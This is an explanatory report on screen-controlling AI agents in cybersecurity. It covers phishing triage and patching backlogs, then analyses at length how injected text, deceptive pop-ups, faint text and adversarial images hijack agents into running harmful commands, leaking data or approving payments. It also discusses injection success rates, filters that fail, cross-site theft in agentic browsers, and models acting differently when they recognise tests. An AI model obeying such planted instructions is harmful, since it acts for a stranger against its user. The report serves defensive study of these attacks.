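Zhang and colleagues also ran a two-week pilot with an organisation's email security analysts. Of the 71 links that still worked, 46 led to phishing pages. TraceScope found 30 of these, while the best classifier found five. Eighteen of the 71 sites blocked the classifiers' automated browser but opened in TraceScope's full desktop browser. Only seven of TraceScope's 30 detections came from these sites, so it had a large advantage even on pages that every tool could open.

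Defenders can also deal with hidden pages without clicking. *PhishParrot* (2025) uses a language model to choose the browser identity and network location most likely to make a site show its phishing page. When the pages stay hidden, *PhishLumos* (2025) looks for connections between the servers and other infrastructure behind a campaign.

The typical TraceScope investigation cost $0.24, compared with $1.33 for two minutes of an analyst's time at $40 an hour. However, 16 of the 39 pages that it cleared in the pilot were phishing. If an analyst rechecked every cleared page, the cost per link would be about $0.24 + (39/71) × $1.33, or $0.97. The saving would fall from 82 per cent to 27 per cent, and slightly further in practice because a few investigations cost far more than the typical one.

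### Consoles, old systems and security products

If a thief is using a clerk's account, an agent with screen control could lock the thief out of programs that have no API. It would sign in to each program as an administrator, find the clerk's account, disable it and check the result. The evidence for this use is limited to proposals and general tests of office work, not measured security results.

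Those general tests suggest that defenders need more reliable agents than attackers do. Suppose the clerk has accounts in 30 programs and an agent has an 86 per cent chance of disabling each one, which is Claude Fable 5's score on short office tasks. On average, about four accounts would stay open, and the chance of closing all 30 would be about 1 per cent (0.86³⁰). A thief with the same success rate could misuse about 26 of the accounts and would consider that a success. The defender can narrow the gap by having a person check each account, but this uses up some of the time the agent saves.

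An agent can check the result of a command more easily than the result of a click. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that a command returns a code indicating success or failure, whereas an agent using a graphical interface has to interpret a screenshot. It also describes shell actions as far more consequential and harder to reverse than graphical ones. That comparison does not hold well for administrators' consoles, where one click can delete a firewall rule or disable the wrong account.

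Screen control could also help with investigations. An analyst following up an alert may need to check an email filter, login records and a device monitor, all from different vendors. An agent could move between their screens without anyone connecting the products first, although many modern ones have APIs that would work better. Researchers have paid little attention to agents that work visually. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 papers and found much more work on text and code than on images. It also found that defensive agents often need human approval and act less independently than offensive ones.

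OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra's extra safety checks against misuse may also pause or stop legitimate security tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task ends. An agent running overnight could therefore stop after closing only half of the clerk's accounts.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a fraud similar to the supplier example. An attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls, and Claude Mythos Preview helped the bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model used a screen. Recognising that a payment request is suspicious mainly takes judgement, and the bank could have supplied the relevant records as text.

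### Simulating ordinary users

Security teams train on simulated networks called cyber ranges. They also set up decoy systems, known as honeypots, to attract and study intruders. Both are more convincing if employees seem to be working there.

Scripts can already provide much of this activity. In *ACTING* (2026), a platform for cyber ranges, simulated users browse the web, create files or respond to phishing on a timeline that trainers can change during the exercise. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a simulated industrial network whose users email each other and have five roles, including staff who fall victim to an attack. *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (2025) explores a more flexible approach, in which language models plan human-like daily schedules for a decoy's users.

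A click-and-type agent could carry out those schedules in ordinary desktop programs, respond to an unexpected message and leave behind half-finished documents. It is less clear whether this would fool an intruder. *PHASE* (2025) cites a survey in which only about 8 per cent of cyber ranges made realistic traffic a priority, and criticises the developers of well-known simulators for assuming, without checking, that their simulated users behave like people. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) lists several studies in which models simulating users gave ratings or responses that differed from those of real people.

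The benefit of graphical control depends on what the intruder can see. An intruder watching the desktop might notice the pointer jumping straight to every button, a pattern that also helps websites detect agents. If the intruder sees only network traffic, a script that produces the same traffic would be just as convincing as an agent.

### The access that defenders already have

These examples raise the general objection that defenders gain less from screen control than attackers do because they own the systems. Defenders may have the source code, administrator passwords and APIs, whereas an intruder may have only a stolen login. One design in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives a single defending agent full administrator rights over every machine in a simulated network. An agent with those rights can install an update or disable user accounts by command, so it has little need to use the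 screen.

Evidence from software repair supports the objection. By May 2026, customers had used Anthropic's code-scanning product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because the first figure isn't limited to serious flaws, but it shows how much a defender can do with source code and the authority to change it.

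The objection is persuasive when the defender is a software vendor, which can read and change its own product. It is much weaker when the defender is a company that only uses the product and is trying to protect its clerk's accounts. Such a company often has no source code, and its administrator may have only a login and a settings page.

Defenders also have more work to do than attackers. A defender with 30 programs has to secure all of them, while an attacker can choose the weakest. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, Army Cyber Institute, 2026) argues that one person can deploy offensive automation with little infrastructure, while defensive automation requires extensive integration, validation and coordination. Screen control can reduce the integration work, but someone still has to check the results and decide when an important system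 can go offline.

Smaller companies could benefit most. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) notes that they often lack round-the-clock security monitoring and mature processes for managing security flaws. They are also the least likely to have someone available to notice when an agent changes the wrong setting.

### The repair backlog of 2026

Whether screen control would speed up repairs depends on what is delaying them. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and its partners use AI to find software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the review counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers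 had received. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

Anthropic's own dashboard lists more patches than VulnCheck counted, but the total of 629 is still only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the dashboard includes every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck used the narrower status in the ledger. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. Many of the reports were recent, so a low share of fixes was partly to be expected.

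The totals published by Anthropic (2026) show roughly where the work has piled up.

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Findings | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting review | About 28,400 | Reproduce the flaw and judge its severity |
| Valid, awaiting a report | Up to 4,147 | Rule out duplicates and write the report |
| With maintainers, awaiting a patch | 4,458 | Assess the report, then write and test a fix |
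| Patch available | 629 | Install it on users' systems |

Very little of the work in the first three rows involves operating an interface. The published flaws are mostly errors in code, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Even in LibreOffice, a desktop office suite, most of the listed flaws concern how the program reads files. People investigate and repair these errors with source code, debuggers and automated tests. Some may have to submit a report through a web form, but that is a small part of work that takes weeks.

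Defenders mainly lack people who can judge the findings. In *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It has sent some reports to maintainers unchecked, usually at their request, which moves the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault. A better model could reduce this work by sending fewer false reports, but adding graphical control would make almost no difference.

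Maintainers' time is also limited once a flaw is confirmed. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up.

The dashboard stops at the release of a patch. Screen control could be most useful in the next stage, when companies install the patch, because some old programs and network devices may require someone to click through an installer or settings page. But Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* notes that most cloud and operating-system vendors already offer automatic patching, often through a simple setting. Screen agents would be needed mainly for systems without automatic patching, and it is unknown how many of those there are.

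Agents could also help test updates before a company installs them widely. An agent could open Harlow Timber's record in a copy of the accounting program, change an address, save it and prepare a dummy payment. *Coding with Eyes* (2026) uses a similar method in software development. Its agent runs a program in a sandbox, looks for visual and logical errors, and reports them for repair and another test. Testing business software this way doesn't require its source code. This use of screen control is plausible, but no one has measured how much patching time it would save.

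Faster testing matters because a hurried update can itself cause an outage. Anthropic recommends automatic updates where that risk is acceptable, and argues that delay is now the greater danger. The balance varies between systems. Let p be the chance that an untested update causes an outage, C the cost of that outage, r the daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw, and L the resulting loss. If testing would catch the fault, a delay of t days is worthwhile when

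pC > rtL

In a hypothetical example, an update has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $50,000 outage, an expected cost of $1,000. If each day without the update carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a $1 million attack, the expected cost of delay is $100 a day, so testing the update first is worthwhile if it takes less than ten days. If AI makes an attack ten times as likely, the limit falls to one day. A week-long manual test would then be too slow, but an agent that finishes overnight could still be worth using. If the agent misses the fault, the company suffers both the delay and the outage.

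## Hostile instructions shown on the screen

Agents that investigate suspected phishing pages read hostile content on purpose, but other click-and-type agents can come across it by accident, because almost any screen can contain something a stranger wrote, such as an email, a product review, an advertisement or the notes on an invoice. Any of these can carry an indirect prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow the stranger's instructions instead of its user's. The same attack can work on agents that read email through an API, but a screen has more places for attackers to put instructions and makes it harder to tell who wrote them.

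### How words on a screen become a click

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to open the latest email from Harlow Timber and update the supplier's record to match. The email is really from a thief, who has added instructions for any AI agent that reads it. The attack uses the same loop that the agent uses for legitimate tasks.

1. The agent opens the email, because it can't do the task without reading it.
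2. The next screenshot contains the mail program's own buttons, the thief's words and perhaps a notification from another program, all as pixels.
3. The model turns the screenshot and the clerk's request into one sequence of tokens and processes them together.
4. The model chooses the next action. Labels in the sequence distinguish the user's request from the screenshot, and training teaches the model to give the user more authority. But this is a learned tendency, not a rule that software enforces, and a persuasive injection can overcome it.
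5. The harness performs the action, which looks the same whether the clerk or the thief prompted it.
6. The thief's words may remain in the model's input for later rounds, so they can keep influencing the agent after it closes the email.

Databases have a similar weakness if a program mixes commands with what people type into a form, because an attacker can then type a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no such separation, and it would be hard to use in a screen agent, because the agent is supposed to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as the date format on a web form or an installer's prompt to restart the computer. The agent has to judge which instructions belong to its task.

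An API makes that judgement easier because it returns only the requested fields and identifies the service they came from. A screenshot includes whatever else is in view, and its pixels don't record where they came from. A web page can draw a box that looks exactly like a message from the operating system. A simple filter for suspicious phrases also can't check an image until other software has extracted the text.

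### Text, pop-ups, hidden content and altered images

The simplest way for attackers to show an agent hostile instructions is to put them in text that anyone could read, such as a comment under an article. Attackers can also use small print, which people tend to skip but an agent may read in full.

Deceptive interface elements, such as a false warning or download button, can exploit an agent's tendency to clear away whatever seems to block its task, even if they never mention AI. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), an early experiment by Zhang, Yu and Yang, added adversarial pop-ups to existing test environments, including *OSWorld*. The agents clicked the pop-ups at an average rate of 86 per cent, and telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not solve the problem. The rate counts clicks, not resulting harm, and the models are now two years old, so the result is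 useful mainly as a record of how poorly early screen agents distinguished real interface elements from deceptive ones.

Some hostile content is invisible to people. A page's code can contain text that the browser never displays, or the page can display text too faint or small for a person to notice. An agent that uses only screenshots never receives the undisplayed text but may read the faint text. An agent that also reads the page's structure may receive both. The structure helps the agent find the right button, but it can also give an attacker another place to put instructions. A person watching the agent would see nothing suspicious until it acted on the text.

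An attacker can also alter an image so that it steers the model without containing any readable words. This takes more work than writing instructions, because the attacker has to adjust the pixels repeatedly until the model produces the desired output.

### From an altered image to a changed file

The September 2026 study *AgentHijack* measured how often such an image causes real damage. The attacker controls one picture on a web page that the agent visits during a harmless task. The picture is meant to make the agent open a terminal and type a harmful command, such as one that copies a private key, changes a settings file or stops a service. The researchers combined 15 malicious goals with two web pages and four harmless tasks, and ran all 120 combinations once on each of five open models. They ran the tests in isolated virtual machines and used web pages they controlled.

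| Stage | Cases out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text contained the full target command | 507 | 84.5% |
| The harness recognised the intended action | 282 | 47.0% |
| The file, setting or service changed as intended | 122 | 20.3% |

Many attacks failed for the same reasons that ordinary tasks fail. The model surrounded the command with explanation that the harness couldn't interpret, or the agent typed into the wrong window. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text in every case but never caused the intended damage, while Qwen3.5-4B caused it in 55.8 per cent of cases. Measured by text alone, UI-TARS would have ranked as the most dangerous of the five models. These results also suggest that agents could become more dangerous when hijacked as they get better at carrying out actions.

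The conditions were very favourable to the attacker. The researchers had access to each model's internals and trained pictures specifically for that model, which outsiders can't do with closed models such as Claude. The picture also had to appear in exactly the right place. In a separate check, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal and type something, so the harmful command departed only slightly from them.

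The study is good evidence that instructions shown on a screen can lead an agent to damage a system, but a poor guide to how often this would happen with a leading product. It also separates the attacker's way in, which was the screenshot, from the cause of the damage, which was a shell command. In one successful run, the agent executed the harmful command and then returned to its original job, so a user who checked only whether the job was finished might not have noticed the attack.

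### Training and detection filters

Developers can train a model to resist injection by showing it simulated pages with planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. They can also add detectors around the model. Many of Anthropic's products use probes that check each tool call's result and flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

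Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat both layers independently. This is a strong defence if the layers make different mistakes, but some attacks might look innocent to both. An email saying that Harlow Timber has changed banks could pass the probe, because suppliers sometimes change banks and the email doesn't have to contain anything that looks like an instruction to an AI system. The new account number could then pass the classifier because the clerk asked for an update.

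Filters and training make an agent less likely to obey an attacker, while measures such as isolation or requiring a person's confirmation limit what the agent can do.

### Rates for agents that use a desktop

Anthropic has published unusually detailed injection rates. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with those of competitors. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not separate coding from screen use or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 was more resistant than earlier models but gave no absolute rates.

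Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical environment without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. The two 200-attempt rates equal 11 and eight out of 14, and Anthropic's later graphical tests have 14 scenarios, so the rates are probably the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once.

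The later tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario, or 2,800 in total. The table gives results with extended thinking, a setting that has the model reason longer before it acts.

| Model and date of test results | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
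|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 17.8% | 78.6% | Not given | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, September | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5, September | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The decline is large by either measure. Rows from the same month are the safest to compare, because Opus 5 has two different results for the same number of scenarios, and the September tests also included changes in how Anthropic's other safeguards handled requests. The difference between 0.18 and 0.07 per cent is three successful attacks, which Anthropic treats as noise.

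In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.39 per cent for Opus 5 without extended thinking. Gray Swan later discovered that thinking had been on during those runs. With thinking off, the rate was 3.57 per cent and the attacker broke four scenarios. A developer who turned thinking off to save money would have had much less protection than Anthropic had reported in July.

### What repeated attempts reveal

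A single rate can hide large differences between scenarios. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86 per cent. After 200 attempts, success would be almost certain. But the measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 per cent, so the attempts can't all have had the same chance. Some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

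Suppose that three of the 14 scenarios were unbreakable and the other 11 were equally vulnerable. Each vulnerable scenario would need a success rate of 0.178 × 14/11, or about 22.7 per cent, to produce the same average. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only in those 11, so the chance of breaking a randomly chosen scenario within ten attempts would be about 73 per cent, not 86. Differences among the 11 would lower it further.

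The same problem affects very low rates. In July, Opus 5's rate of 0.54 per cent came from about 15 successful attempts, all in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker in that scenario would have a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The average would understate the risk to a company whose daily work resembled that scenario.

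Shade learns from its failures, so its attempts aren't really independent. Anthropic also points out that real attackers seldom know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts may expose the attackers. However, an attacker can make a thousand attempts by sending the same email to a thousand agents instead of repeatedly attacking one.

### Filters seem to help less on the screen

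Probes often stopped a larger share of attacks in coding tests than in graphical ones. With Fable 5, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded by 75 per cent in the original coding test, from 9.70 to 2.42 per cent, but by only 23 per cent in the graphical test. With Opus 4.8, the reductions were 70 and 28 per cent. Sonnet 5 without extended thinking was an exception, with a 79 per cent reduction in the graphical test.

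Hostile content in a screenshot may be harder to detect because it can resemble an ordinary part of the interface. The difference could also come from the scenarios, which weren't the same in the two tests. Showing the same model the same instructions as text and in a screenshot would help settle this. If the difference remains, graphical control makes injection worse partly by weakening the defences.

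### Rates for agents that use a browser

Anthropic tests its browser agents separately. Professional testers prepare the attacks, the agent gets ten attempts at each scenario, and software checks whether the injection worked. The July test had 129 scenarios and the September test 110. Extended thinking was on for the results below.

| Model and date of test results | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
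|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

Auto mode made a much larger difference here than probes did in the desktop tests. Without safeguards, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and with auto mode only one did. It isn't clear how much of the reduction came from the probes and how much from the classifier that reviews actions. The tables also omit results for probes without auto mode. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the tests, always has probes on, so users who turn auto mode off have more protection than the first column shows and less than the last.

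More capable models are not always harder to hijack. Mythos 5 was more capable than Sonnet 5 but far easier to hijack. Extended thinking does not always help either. In the browser, the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5 per cent with extended thinking and 17.8 per cent without it.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, from late 2025, reported an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4 per cent with the newest ones. These rates aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent, because the earlier test used different attacks, made by an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The higher rate for Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't show that the models became easier to hijack.

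A safeguard against misuse probably made some of the remaining hijackings easier. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the September browser test, that model was Opus 4.8, which handled about 11 per cent of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. That implies a success rate of about 17 per cent against Opus 4.8, compared with less than 1 per cent against Fable 5.1. The attempts that triggered the switch may have been harder to resist in any case.

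### What a result of zero means

No attack on Opus 5 with auto mode succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in July. That doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

so a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent is still consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. Here p is the chance that an attacker breaks a scenario within ten attempts.

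If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit for a single attempt would be lower, about 0.23 per cent. They probably weren't, because each scenario contributed ten attempts under similar conditions, and a model that resists an attack once is likely to resist it again. A limit based on the number of scenarios is therefore more cautious.

Both calculations assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, and that assumption may be the larger source of error. Testers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on newer models. A determined attacker would design new attacks for the current model, which the statistical limit does not cover.

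### Comparisons between companies

The broadest comparison is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the company built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Competitors in public contests try to make agents take harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan collects attacks that work on several models and tests them on others. The scenarios include coding, tool use and control of graphical interfaces.

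The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent.

In September, Gray Swan's larger version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, was 9.2 per cent, and most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. The updated attacks and scenarios are a likely reason, though Anthropic had also begun to include answers from fallback models.

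Anthropic's lead is large, and the test conditions don't seem to explain it, since the Claude models ran without injection-specific filters while other companies' models may have had some. However, both sets of figures come from Anthropic's system cards, and neither includes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models. The September figures are also not Anthropic's latest, because its November system card for Fable 5.2 covers prompt injection too, judging by the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

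The benchmark also offers the most direct evidence that graphical control adds to the risk. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time in graphical scenarios, 0.3 per cent in coding and 0.0 per cent in other tool use. The coding figure doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone, because Opus 4.8 answered in about half of the coding runs. But switching to Opus 4.8 didn't raise the success rate on this benchmark, so it doesn't explain why attacks succeeded most often in graphical scenarios. The scenarios differed between categories, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the screen itself.

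### Solved, or suppressed on known tests

The argument that leading models have nearly solved the problem rests on how fast they have improved. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved injection through the browser, but noted that the zero rate depended on auto mode. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

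A year earlier, experts were far more pessimistic. Willison (2025) quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In late 2025, Anthropic itself described injection as "far from a solved problem". An attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios would have been surprising then, even with the safeguards on.

Alternatively, training and filters may have suppressed the attacks known to testers without fixing the underlying weakness. The strongest evidence comes from coding agents. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as before. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent of attempts, and the attacker broke all 40 scenarios. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at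 least once in every scenario.

Fable 5.1's results are more encouraging. The new attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts, but none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself led to a successful attack. All the successes came on requests that Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had sent to the older Opus 4.8, so the requests Fable 5.1 handled weren't a random sample.

Anthropic describes the new attacker as a stress test that is much more permissive than real conditions. The attacker trained on the same scenarios in which Anthropic then used it, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. Still, the experiment shows that a low rate can depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan built the new version for coding only, so Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07 per cent in the desktop test comes from a weaker attacker. These figures don't show whether that rate would stay as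 low against a similarly improved attacker.

Outside reports also show that defences can fail in ways the companies' tests don't reveal. In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by Johann Rehberger, an experienced injection researcher, who says it gets past auto mode 80 per cent of the time. The target was a coding agent, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for screen agents, but it shows that someone with a new idea can defeat a defence that performed almost perfectly in Anthropic's browser tests.

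Earlier in the year, according to VentureBeat, the security company PromptArmor used a document planted in a connected folder to make Claude Cowork send out a user's confidential files. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Because the attack didn't require a screen, it too shows a weakness of agents in general.

*LivePI*, a May 2026 benchmark, tested agents against 169 attacks in a working virtual machine with real but controlled email, chat, files and web content. Across the five models, overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 per cent. Most of the models resisted all 50 attacks placed in public code snippets, but at least two of the four attacks that used links succeeded against every model. Four attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but a company that tested only the snippets could easily overestimate its agent's safety. These agents used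 a mixture of tools, so the results again concern injection in general.

Models may also recognise when someone is testing them, which casts further doubt on laboratory results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this recognition appeared to influence a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's general behaviour tests. Those weren't injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the recognition changes behaviour. The effect could be hard to isolate in injection tests, because the same features of a page may lead a model to suspect both a test and an attack.

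On this evidence, injection is much harder against the best-defended models than it was in early 2026, but the problem isn't solved. The low rates measure resistance to particular attackers, and they would justify confidence only if attackers stopped improving. The results also don't apply to the many agents that run on other models or without comparable filters.

Even an attack with a low success rate can be worthwhile, because one page can reach many agents at almost no extra cost. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1 per cent for a single attempt. If 100,000 agents with that rate read a hostile page, it would hijack about 100 of them. The attacker's profit would depend on what those agents could reach, including any accounts their users were already logged in to.

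## Logged-in accounts, website boundaries and misdirected clicks

An agent in the clerk's own browser may be able to use every account the clerk has open. When the clerk signs in to the company's payroll site, for example, the site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site then relies mainly on this cookie to recognise the clerk. If the clerk asks an agent only to look up Harlow Timber's phone number, but a planted instruction sends it to the payroll site, the agent can change salaries there because its click on "Approve" arrives with the same cookie as a click by the clerk.

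### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

In security research, ambient authority is power that a program has merely because of where it runs, whether or not the task needs it. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for copying a live desktop and undoing an agent's changes to it. The paper lists browser cookies, keys for remote servers, personal files and internal services among the things an agent may inherit from its user.

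They also measured how little of this power a task uses. Their test computer offered more than 400 system calls (requests programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file) and held more than 100,000 files. Across a range of *OSWorld* tasks, an agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. People doing the same tasks also used only a small part of what was available.

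An operating system could therefore deny an agent most files without interfering with its work, if it knew in advance which ones the task needed. But the measurement doesn't cover online accounts. A browser needs only a few files to store the cookies for every site the clerk uses, and a click that changes a phone number may use the same system calls as one that changes a salary. Restricting files and system calls would protect the clerk's private documents but not the payroll site.

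A program's excess authority becomes dangerous when someone else can direct it. Norm Hardy named this problem the "confused deputy" in 1988, in a lightly altered true story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

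Hardy's compiler had used its own permission for someone who lacked it, though nobody had broken into the compiler. It could misuse that permission in only one way, whereas an agent has access to many unrelated accounts, and a stranger can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language.

### When an agent reads across websites

Browsers already prevent one common form of this abuse. Under the same-origin policy, code from one website can't read or change another website's pages, so a hostile page in one tab can't read the clerk's email in another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port. The policy also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many sites do with advertisements.

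However, the policy restricts websites, not the user, who can read both tabs and copy text between them. An agent that uses the browser as a person does may be able to do the same, and a hostile page can try to exploit this.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They considered an attacker who controls a web page, or a frame inside one, and has no other access to the user's computer. They assumed that this attacker can sometimes succeed at prompt injection, and asked what the browser would still prevent.

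The researchers' test pages described a fictional person called Alice. On one page she liked cats, and in a frame from a different site she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when the researchers asked about Alice's favourite animals, it had read content from both sites. They counted a behaviour as present if it occurred once and repeated unsuccessful requests at least three times.

| Browser agent | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page for the user | Followed the test page's instructions | Read a masked password |
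|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No | No |

The first four could read another site's content and enter text into a page, which is enough to steal data. An injection could direct the agent to summarise everything on the page, including the other site's frame, and put the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated on Atlas that a page could steal from a frame and that a frame could steal from the page around it. Theft by a frame is more realistic, because many sensitive sites block other pages from embedding them, but an email site might well display a hostile advertisement.

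For the other three, the researchers found the necessary conditions but no working injection. Their basic test also favored the attacker, because the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified. Atlas complied, while the others refused to follow instructions from a web page. The researchers had also set Claude to act without asking for confirmation before each action. The study therefore demonstrated theft in one browser and showed that the other three depended heavily on their models' resistance to injection.

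That is a large change from an ordinary browser, which enforces the policy whatever the page contains. A browser maker would have to treat a flaw as serious if it let one hostile page in a thousand read a user's email, whereas an agent would count as very well defended if prompt injections succeeded against it at a similar rate.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe two related attacks. In the first, a hostile site makes the agent submit a form on another site rather than steal from it. The second needs no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined information from different sites in their chat histories, so an agent that had read a false phone number for a bank on a phishing page could later give that number in answer to an innocent question. The agent might have recognised the page as phishing but no longer link the number to that page.

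Edge's agent was an exception. It read other open tabs without asking permission, but it couldn't type into pages, so it had no obvious way to send out what it read. Firefox's agent was even more restricted. It received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise the page, and that text left out the contents of frames.

Screenshots are one reason the boundary between websites disappears, since they combine content from several sites into a single image. Atlas and Claude read only the visible part of a frame from another site, which suggests that they relied on screenshots. Gemini and Comet also read text outside the visible area, so they must have had another source, such as the page's structure. Removing screenshots would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

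Microsoft, which partly funded the study, responded constructively to the findings, as did Brave and Google. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, though Perplexity also declined the report, according to a later account by the University of Washington. OpenAI's objection describes the evidence accurately but doesn't address the researchers' main point that a browser should still separate websites after an injection succeeds.

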